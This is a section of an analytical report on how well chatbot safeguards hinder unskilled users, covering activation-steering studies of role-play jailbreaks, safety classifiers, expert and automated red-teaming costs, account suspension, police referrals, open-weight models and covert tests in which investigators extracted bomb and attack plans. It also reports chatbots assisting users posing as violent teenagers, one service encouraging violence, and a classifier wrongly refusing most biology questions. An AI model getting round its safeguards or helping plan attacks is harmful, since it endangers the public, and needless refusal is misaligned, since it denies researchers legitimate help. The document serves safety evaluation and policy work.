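If a persona and refusal are separate, strengthening refusal may not be enough to stop a role-play jailbreak. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested this on Falcon-Mamba-7B. Most chatbots use attention to relate each token to earlier ones, but this model carries information forward in a running summary. The researchers used a simple detector to flag harmful requests from the model's activations, then edited the activations while the model answered. They tested each edit on 200 harmful requests phrased as role-play.

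| Edit | Role-play attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Do both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona had almost no effect on its own, but it more than halved the successes that remained after strengthening refusal. Strengthening refusal across several layers raised the number of answers that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200, but 30.0% of attempts still succeeded. In some of the successful attempts, the model disclaimed any harmful purpose, then drifted back into character and gave the harmful answer, which may explain why also suppressing the persona helped. Strengthening refusal further produced garbled text.

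The same approach had much less effect on Mistral-7B, a model that does use attention, lowering success from 86.0% to 51.0%. In another test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised success from 63.5% to 78.0%. With a different set of persona prompts, the combined edit cut success on Mistral from 97.0% to 5.0%, though in a single run. It did not transfer to two models with other designs. The separation between persona and refusal may well be common, but this way of exploiting it needs adjusting for each model and perhaps for each kind of prompt.

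The method also adds little as a defence. Bosco and Srinivasan report that their main edit, which strengthens refusal whenever the detector fires, only matches a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal at the same moment. Both approaches therefore depend on the detector. A persona prompt stopped it from firing on one model, but detectors trained only on plain requests flagged every harmless request in a jailbreak format on several models, much as Claude v1.3 had refused its harmless control.

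In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the model in its normal character instead of suppressing a particular bad one. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, and compared the activations with those of the default assistant. The roles differed mainly in how assistant-like they were, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. A similar pattern appears in models with only pre-training, so post-training seems to select and adjust a character that partly exists already. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties the model to that character only loosely.

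These models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when prompted with a persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without one. The persona's distance from the default assistant character explains only part of this increase, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from it but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the character that replaces it affects how likely that behaviour is.

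To keep the model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a floor on how assistant-like its activations could be:

new activations = h + v × max(τ − h · v, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the assistant direction (with length 1) and τ is the floor. If the activity along v is below the floor, the edit raises it to the floor and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Applying the edit across a band of layers in two of the models cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Even with this large reduction, if 80% of attempts had succeeded before, about 32% still would.

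None of those four tests measured fiction, where one would expect performance to suffer. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) finds that leading models already play villains less well than heroes, and are worst at traits such as deceit and manipulation. Keeping a model closer to its default character could make it even worse at playing villains, which would affect novelists and game designers, whose requests are mostly legitimate.

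Chua and colleagues tried to build the repair into training by making the harm and refusal signals rise together, both when a model reads a request and when it writes an answer. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The rate for jailbreaks built on fictional scenarios fell to 1.0% on both models. Qwen refused fewer harmless requests on both tests used, while Llama refused fewer on one and about as many on the other. The method also worked on models of about 70 billion parameters. The jailbreak success rates don't include the persona prompts from the earlier analysis, but after training, those prompts produced activations much more like those of plainly harmful requests.

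Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, used role-play to strengthen refusals. They had a language model describe an honest, kind and competent character and answer personality and values questionnaires as that character would. They then trained other models on the answers, together with a small number of refusals. They report that these models resisted unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak better than models given standard refusal training, and refused fewer harmless requests. This fits the idea that refusals last longer when they belong to the character the model is playing, although the study doesn't establish that this is why the method works.

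### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Researchers ran all of these internal experiments on open models, many with only 7 to 14 billion parameters, because the experiments require reading and editing the activations. Chua and colleagues found the same separation between harm and refusal in five families of models, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that refusal directions carry over between models with quite different designs. Leading commercial models probably have something similar inside them, since developers also train them to refuse and to play characters. This is an inference, because the papers include no direct measurements from closed models.

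The success rates transfer to other systems much less well than the general mechanism does. A company may have trained its model on thousands of role-play attempts, and it can add separate classifiers that screen the conversation and may still block an answer after the model slips out of its default character. But a repair that works against a fixed set of prompts may fail against people who adapt to it, and Chua and colleagues did not test theirs against attackers who knew how it worked.

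People who have a model's weights can probably remove these repairs, as they can other safeguards. Chua and colleagues found that about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo their training.

The studies also count answers whether or not they are useful. When Zhong and Li suppressed refusal in Llama, 56.2% of the responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42.2% complied with the request. These figures come from automated judges, which did not test whether a novice could have used the responses.

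## How much do safeguards still hinder an unskilled user?

No safeguard on a public chatbot stops everybody, so it is more useful to ask how much time and skill a particular person needs to get past it, and how likely they are to be caught. An expert may need an afternoon to find a jailbreak that a beginner would never find, but a beginner can copy a published one in minutes until the company fixes the weakness. Most measurements describe experts or automated attacks, so applying them to novices takes some interpretation.

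### Trained refusals

The model's own refusals are the first layer of protection, and alone they often do little to hinder a user. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues mostly got sensitive biological information without much trouble. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), finds that leading models answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

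The institute compared models' scores on a hard science benchmark with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The amount of work a company puts into its defences seems to matter more, which fits Wei and colleagues' 2023 argument that larger models would not solve the problem of jailbreaks by themselves.

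### Classifiers and wrongful refusals

Much of the recent improvement has come from adding classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote down which kinds of content to allow and forbid, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on those examples. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased computing by about 24% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

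Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration version of the classifiers in February 2025, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Anyone could have reused that jailbreak if its finder had published it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a newer version that needed far less computing and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The rate can be much higher for some users. If one request in 200 is about biology, and every wrongful refusal falls on those requests, then 10% of biology questions are wrongly refused. Biologists can therefore find a chatbot close to useless even when the average refusal rate is low, as some presumably did when the classifier in Claude Fable 5 diverted almost every question they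 asked.

A company could also look safe if its models refuse too much, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The index also includes a test of whether models still refuse under common kinds of attack.

### What it costs to break a whole system

The AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier one in ten minutes because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The later one took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to do the same.

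Even so, the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Safeguards have also improved unevenly across subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's team of attackers, gives jailbreaking times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Part of the gap exists because companies often train classifiers for one subject and rely on the model's own refusals for others. Biology is also easier to restrict than hacking, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

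Safeguards against hacking advice can still take experts hours to break. In May 2026, the institute's experts needed about six hours to get such advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies's comparison involved a different system, so the two times do not show a trend.

The time experts take to break a system can also make it look weaker than it would be against an outsider. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with no safeguards, and internal policy documents for tests in 2025. A criminal would have none of these. The article also reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. The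 experts' success therefore made the product harder for the next attacker to break, which a single figure in hours doesn't capture.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models in July 2026. They calculated how much money an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

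| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for the weakest field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

These prices leave out most of the skill involved. A novice does not have FAR.AI's toolkit and probably couldn't build it, so $58 is too low for someone starting from nothing. It may be too high for someone who finds a working jailbreak online, and FAR.AI notes that parts of some successful attacks were already public. The researchers also held back some attacks and describe their figures as assuming little effort. For some models, adding expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

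The large gap in cost between models matters more than the cost of breaking any one of them. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so the obstacle is roughly the cost of breaking the weakest model that is good enough for the purpose. If Fable 5 has dangerous knowledge that its competitors lack, its strong safeguards help protect that knowledge. The extra protection on the two best-protected models adds little for information that all four can provide.

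How much safeguards hinder a novice probably depends mostly on whether a working jailbreak is in circulation. If one is, a patient user can find it with a search engine and use it. If not, the user has to find a new one, which for a well-defended model is a research problem that most novices would fail to solve. How quickly companies find and fix published jailbreaks may therefore matter more for novices than how long an expert takes to invent one.

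### Getting an answer and getting a good one

Early research on jailbreaks often counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse. In 2024, Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this had greatly exaggerated the threat, because many of the answers were vague, wrong or beside the point. They proposed grading each answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it was and from 1 to 5 for how convincing:

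score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but gets the lowest grade for both specificity and convincingness. A fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. Many jailbreaks with high reported success rates scored poorly on this measure.

To find out why, the researchers applied jailbreaks to a model that already rarely refused. Its answers still got worse, so the jailbreaks were degrading the model's work as well as making it less likely to refuse. This is plausible, since many jailbreaks make the model do something awkward while it answers.

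It is hard to measure the loss on dangerous questions, because checking the answers requires experts and sometimes a laboratory. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues got round this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. They defined the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

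tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model solves 90% of problems normally and 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The largest tax the paper reports is 92%, but the tax varied a great deal among jailbreaks, and how often a jailbreak worked did not reliably predict how much it reduced accuracy.

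The best jailbreaks of current systems seem to avoid most of this loss of accuracy. The AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks get forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It timed how long its experts took to find a jailbreak for different models and subjects, and stopped the clock only when they had an attack that accurate. The results show that each system had a jailbreak with little or no loss of accuracy, but they don't measure the answers a beginner would get from improvised or copied jailbreaks, which may still be considerably worse.

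A beginner is also less likely than an expert to notice that an answer is garbled. But models have improved so much that a degraded answer from a 2026 model could be better than a normal answer from a 2024 model. The old finding that jailbroken answers are often poor therefore gives little reassurance now, especially about jailbreaks that experts have refined and shared.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they provide, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A jailbreak that always works but produces only vague answers should get a low grade for capability. Ease of use is the most informative criterion for this topic, because a jailbreak that only specialists can operate does little for a novice.

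### Suspended accounts

A refusal delays the user by a few seconds, after which they can try again. Suspending accounts makes repeated attempts harder. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system, announced by OpenAI in October 2026, that will be able to end a ChatGPT conversation automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming somebody. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. The company also acts against organised misuse, and had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and the time of a report covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

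A rough calculation shows why suspension matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that tests AI security, estimates the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. For two models released in November 2026, it is 1.4% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and 5.7% (Google's Gemini 4 Neon). If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per attempt. Now suppose that every failed attempt also carries a chance q that the company closes the account for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

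p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

| Situation | p = 1.4% | p = 5.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts, no suspensions | 25% | 69% |
| Unlimited attempts, q = 5% | 22% | 55% |
| Unlimited attempts, q = 20% | 7% | 23% |

The values of q are invented, because companies don't publish the real ones. Attempts also aren't independent. If a model defends well against one request and poorly against another, repeating the first gains little. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so a novice's attempts would probably succeed less often. But the table shows that a low success rate per attempt protects very little unless something limits the number of attempts.

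Offenders can open another account or switch to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, and usually combine them with websites and social media. Each company then sees only part of the operation, which may look harmless by itself.

### Human review and the police

Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff then decide what they mean. Human review is necessary because novelists, historians and frightened people also write about violence, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges. But reviewers can make mistakes. A lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* alleges that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that staff restored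 it after a review the next day. According to the complaint, the chats named people he was targeting. Prosecutors later charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

Reviewers also have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, where a mass shooting had taken place. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI had banned an account the previous June without alerting the police. The ban removed the user's access to one chatbot but put no other limit on what they could do.

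OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't specified a target, a method and a time. On 30 October 2026, it announced that it had made more than 200 of these referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that little can be concluded from this figure. The announcement gave no total for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. The figure could reflect more dangerous users, better detection, a lower threshold for reporting, or more people using ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those details.

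One case shows how a referral works. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he intended to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded places she often went, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* (2026). OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

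OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the report to the FBI as having plausibly prevented harm. That is reasonable, though nobody can know whether the suspect would have acted. The case has little to do with uplift, because disclosing a plan put him at risk of arrest and would have done so even if ChatGPT had refused every request.

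A less clear-cut case comes from Brazil, where police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI about chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and, Rijo reports, argues that investigators received only the man's side of the conversations. Referrals can lead to the detention of people whom no court has convicted, so a company that keeps lowering its threshold for referrals will harm some innocent users.

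Police can also obtain chat records by requesting them. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 in the first half of 2026. Requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. The totals include every kind of investigation, so they don't measure violent crime. But they suggest that police increasingly treat chatbot accounts as a normal source of evidence, which makes planning a crime with a chatbot riskier for the user.

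Detection works best when users reveal what they want to do, and refusals work best when the request is plainly dangerous. Both are much less effective against someone who hides the purpose and asks a series of ordinary technical questions. But breaking a plan into innocent-looking questions takes some understanding of the subject, which many novices lack. The risk of being caught may deter these novices more than refusals do, if they know that companies read flagged chats and report some of them.

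### Open-weight models

None of these obstacles need apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own equipment, because the developer never sees what the user types. The AI Security Institute finds that basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply, and Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Sometimes even the original safeguards barely hinder an unskilled user. For *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking and terrorism. The model still had a weakness already known from its predecessor.

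DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also fairly close to the best closed models in capability. The AI Security Institute found that it and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A user who switches from a well-defended closed model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore loses about half a year of progress, at least in hacking, and faces almost no effective safeguards.

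Novices still face some obstacles. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an ordinary laptop, so many people will use them through a hosting company, which can choose to screen requests and keep records. Running a model privately takes money and some technical knowledge, though much less than building a weapon. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, but their answers contain less information and more mistakes. These obstacles probably deter people who act on impulse more than people who spend months preparing.

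The AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the most capable closed models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn that a capability exists and when malicious people can easily use it. During that time, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can tighten controls on dangerous materials. But a buffer of four to seven months is short for passing a law or equipping laboratories, and it helps only if defenders act during it. Its length may also differ between biology and hacking. The institute also sees early evidence that filtering some dangerous material out of the training data can work while preserving harmless abilities, but considers it unclear how precise or effective this will be in practice.

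## What do covert tests by investigators show?

In a covert test, investigators posing as ordinary users examine a chatbot as sold, with its refusals, classifiers and account checks working. Three such tests published in 2026 dealt with explosives and armed attacks. They are good evidence that chatbots will provide dangerous information, and the BBC's test is good evidence that some of it is accurate. None of the tests compared chatbot users with people who had only a search engine.

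### Four chatbots and two attack scenarios

US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate how people could misuse commercial AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the office consulted experts and then chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four most used chatbots as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The results list the chatbots only as Platforms A to D.

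Random assignment kept the investigators from matching each chatbot with the scenario they expected it to handle worst. But unlike in an uplift trial, every attempt used a chatbot, so the assignment didn't allow a comparison with search.

All four chatbots produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in under 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. At least one chatbot provided enough information to help someone build a very large bomb and avoid detection, according to the report, as quoted in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

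Kevin Walsh, who directs the office's technology and cybersecurity audits, told reporters that the safeguards "didn't work". The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an AI-written comparison of news coverage, contrasts this with the written report, which describes safeguards that activated and were then bypassed. The report's description is more useful, because the safeguards in all four tests detected a problem at some point but responded too weakly or too late. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) recounts that one company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had given them the information. Another chatbot erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

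A user whose account is locked late still has the plan, but the lock could lead the company to review the conversation and call the police before anyone acts on the plan. The test ended once the investigators had their plans, so it provides little evidence about how well companies would catch a real plotter.

The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. They also found mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong place, and a site visit for another revealed obstacles that would have made the attack harder, Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. "Feasible" therefore means that the investigators judged the plans could work, even if some details were wrong. A real attacker could find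 the same mistakes by visiting the site, at some risk of being noticed. Kenney thought terrorists could not get this kind of local, practical knowledge from manuals.

The office tested each chatbot only once, and its report acknowledges that the sample was not statistically significant. A short calculation shows how little the sample says about success rates. If n tests out of n succeed, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is:

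lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

With four successes in four tests, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 40%, but that treats four different products as if they were one. For a single chatbot with one success in one test, the lower limit is 2.5%, which rules out almost nothing. The test therefore can't show which chatbot is safest or how often another team would succeed. One success is enough, though, to show that determined people can get such plans from leading chatbots.

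### How the companies replied

The four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring, and none denied that people can extract dangerous information from chatbots. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get such information by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google said the office had tested earlier models.

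Google's point is fair, and it applies to almost any published test of a chatbot. But an old test can also understate the current danger, because newer models are more capable, and a jailbreak that gets past their improved safeguards may produce a better plan than the ones the office obtained.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that the investigators had used a paid American account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. If so, the result may not apply to free accounts. But an offender in the United States can also buy a subscription. Payment usually leaves a record of who the customer is, though this is more useful to police than it is a barrier to the attempt.

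The companies also argued that the test had no control group to show whether the investigators could have found the same material with a search engine. This is the most important objection, and it applies equally to the other two tests.

### Instructions that worked

The BBC's test did more to check whether the answers were correct. *La BBC logra que dos asistentes de IA le den instrucciones correctas* (Vázquez, 2026) reports that chatbot specialists, not members of the public, got past the safeguards of versions of Gemini and Grok and obtained detailed instructions for making an explosive device. A licensed explosives specialist then built one and detonated it at a controlled site. Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, called the instructions credible, according to *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026).

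A working device shows that at least some of the instructions were good enough for a competent person to follow. This addresses a reasonable doubt about such reports, because a transcript can look alarming to a journalist but be useless in practice.

The investigation doesn't show that a novice could have followed the instructions. A specialist can interpret an ambiguous step correctly and may fix a small mistake without thinking about it. A beginner might not recognise the mistake, and with explosives could be injured before anyone else. The specialist also had a licence. The British government responded to the investigation partly by pointing to Britain's strict explosives laws, which make materials harder to obtain however good the instructions are.

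The same specialist could probably have built a working device from a printed manual. The US Department of Justice found dozens of publications on the subject in 1997, and the detonation is no evidence that the chatbots' instructions were any better. To test this, the BBC would have needed a second set of instructions, found by search alone, and someone to judge both sets without knowing where each came from.

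The BBC's later tests give more evidence about how long a fix lasts. Faisal (2026), in *BBC Investigation*, reports that the BBC obtained the instructions in April using publicly available techniques. When it tried the same techniques four months later, most of the models refused. In October, researchers at FAR.AI used similar public techniques and got detailed information from many models, again including versions of Gemini and Grok.

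Google replied that the version tested earlier was no longer available and that its latest updates block known jailbreaks. That may be true, but the same assurance in August would not have ruled out FAR.AI's success two months later. Companies seem able to block a particular technique within a few months, and perhaps much faster, since the BBC's retest gives only an upper limit. They are less good at blocking close variations of it. A novice who copies an old jailbreak will therefore often fail, while one who finds a recent variation may succeed. FAR.AI's staff are specialists, so their success doesn't show how easily a beginner would find that variation.

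### Testers posing as 13-year-olds

In the third test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and CNN's investigations unit posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland to test ten popular chatbots, according to AFP's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and bombings. The researchers put clues in their messages that should have made a chatbot suspicious, such as racist remarks or language from misogynist forums.

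Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged the supposed attackers, doing so in 76% of its responses. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

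These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as assistance. Security Management reports that ChatGPT gave maps of a high school's campus to a user interested in school violence. Many schools publish such maps for visitors. Detailed advice on choosing a weapon is more serious, but a simple count of assisting responses weights the two equally. A chatbot that provides public maps in 90% of its responses may be less useful to an attacker than one that provides expert advice in 20%.

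Souly, Lu and colleagues proposed a partial remedy by grading jailbroken answers on how specific and convincing they were. These grades would still not measure uplift, because a search engine can return the same specific, convincing answer as its first result. The chatbot's uplift over search is probably close to zero for the campus map.

CCDH, however, was testing whether chatbots would refuse to help a user who showed signs of violent intent. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argued that the requests should have led to "an immediate and total refusal". On that view, it doesn't matter much whether the information is available elsewhere. A shopkeeper should not sell a knife to a customer who says he wants to stab his classmates, even if the shop next door sells the same one. The test is strong evidence that most of these chatbots, at the time, would have failed to respond properly to a troubled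 teenager who gave clear signs of violent intent.

It also found that Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases. Encouragement might make someone more willing to attack without making them more able to. Uplift trials would miss this danger because they measure only ability. Ordinary search results can include pages that encourage violence, but a search engine doesn't reply personally to the user over a long conversation.

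Ahmed called the risk "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as evidence. The ten chatbots faced the same kinds of request, so the large differences between them suggest that companies can do much better when a user's intent is visible. But "entirely" is too strong, because Claude was also one of the four chatbots that produced an attack plan for GAO. The two results are consistent if the CCDH researchers let their supposed intentions show while the government investigators hid theirs, as Anthropic's reply implies. A chatbot that is good at recognising an angry teenager can still be deceived by a patient adult who lies about why he is asking.

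### What is missing without a comparison group

| Test | Who made the requests | How the testers assessed the answers | Group using search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Government investigators | Research, surveillance and expert interviews | None |
| BBC | Specialists in chatbots | A licensed specialist built a device | None |
| CCDH and CNN | Researchers posing as teenagers | Researchers judged whether each response assisted | None |

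The published results don't show how much the chatbots helped, because the government investigators didn't also attempt the same four plans with only a search engine. If they had, they might have produced four feasible plans in two days each, which would mean the chatbots only saved time. Or they might have given up on all four after a month, which would mean the chatbots made an enormous difference.

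The investigators also had advantages over novices, because they investigate for a living and could consult experts. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A beginner might take far longer to get past the safeguards, or might accept a poor plan because it looked professional. But an experienced investigator is probably good at research without a chatbot. Someone who is bad at research has more to gain from a tool that does it for them, so a novice could get more uplift than the investigators, even if the novice's plan were worse.

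The CCDH test comes closest to ordinary use, since its testers posed as teenagers who made little effort to hide what they wanted. But adults wrote the messages, and nobody checked what a real teenager could have done with the replies.

Hassan told reporters the day before the report's release that, if Congress doesn't act, it is "a question of when, not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. This could mean that an attacker will use a chatbot during planning, or that a chatbot will enable an attack that would otherwise have failed or never taken place. The first is very likely because so many people now use chatbots for so many purposes, and past attackers used search engines, maps and telephones in the same way. The test supports this first claim by showing that safeguards would not reliably prevent such use. The second claim is much stronger, and the test provides little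 evidence for it.

That distinction affects which policies the tests justify. Raw Story reports that Hassan wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards and to require companies to report illegal activity to the police. The benefit of blocking a model depends on how much it adds to what people can already get from search and existing models, which these tests did not measure. The case for reporting depends much less on uplift. If a company's safeguards detect that a user is planning a bombing, the police would want to know even if every fact in the conversation came from a library. Reporting also has drawbacks, including the risk of detaining innocent people.

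### Is saving weeks of work uplift?

GAO accepts that the information was not new, but says the chatbots put it together into workable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". Uplift includes doing a task faster, so saving that much time would be very large uplift, even if a patient person could eventually have reached the same plan by searching.

The reply is right about what uplift means and about a real weakness in the argument that everything is already on the internet. A search engine returns separate pages, some of them wrong, and the user has to choose between them and combine them. That may be the hardest part of planning for a novice. If some novices could never do it themselves, help that saves an expert time would give those novices a new ability.

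But the office recorded only how long the work took with a chatbot, and the published summary of its test describes no attempt to time the same work without one. The "weeks or months" is better understood as an informed estimate. It may also be calendar time rather than working time. Someone who spends an hour each evening on research needs more than a month to do 40 hours of work, which an investigator can do in a week at the office. If the 12 hours with the chatbot were steady work, the fair comparison is with 40 hours, and the chatbot made planning about three times faster. Comparing half a day with a month would suggest that it was about 60 times faster.

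Planning is also only part of an attack. If a plot takes 20 weeks, with three spent on research and 17 on obtaining materials, building and preparing, a chatbot that cuts the research to half a day shortens the plot by about 15%. If research takes 16 of the 20 weeks, the chatbot shortens the plot by almost 80%. The first case seems closer to the truth for bombings, where materials and practical skill are serious obstacles. Research might take up a larger share of the time in an attack with a weapon the person already owns, but such attacks also need less research.

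Time can matter for another reason, which is that people give up, change their minds or attract attention while they are still reading. If a proportion d of would-be attackers drops out each week, the share remaining after w weeks is:

share remaining = (1 − d)^w

Suppose research takes six weeks. If 10% of the people remaining drop out each week, only 53% finish, so a chatbot that cut the six weeks to a day would nearly double the number who reach the next stage. If 1% drop out each week, 94% finish anyway, and the chatbot would add only about 6%. These rates are invented, and some of the people the chatbot helped through the research would drop out later. How much a saving of several weeks matters therefore depends on the dropout rate, which none of the covert tests tried to estimate.

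The government test is a good reason to expect that chatbots speed up the planning of this kind of attack, but only weak evidence of how much. Most people who have used a chatbot to plan a holiday or compare insurance policies would expect it to save some time, and it would be surprising if this weren't also true of planning a crime. It is much harder to say whether chatbots save enough time, at a difficult enough stage, to let people succeed who would otherwise have failed.

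Investigators could learn more at fairly low cost by adding a small uplift trial to their next covert test. Novices would write plans for a harmless stand-in task, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If 30% of the search group and 80% of the chatbot group produced a workable plan, the trial would need about a dozen people in each group by the standard approximation, though a small trial should include rather more to be safe. An effect as large as "hours, rather than weeks or months" would be easy to detect. Detecting smaller effects would take many more participants, but Congress would learn more about uplift from a trial that ruled out a very large effect than from another demonstration that safeguards can fail.

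## Do chatbots help novices with the knowledge and planning behind a biological attack?

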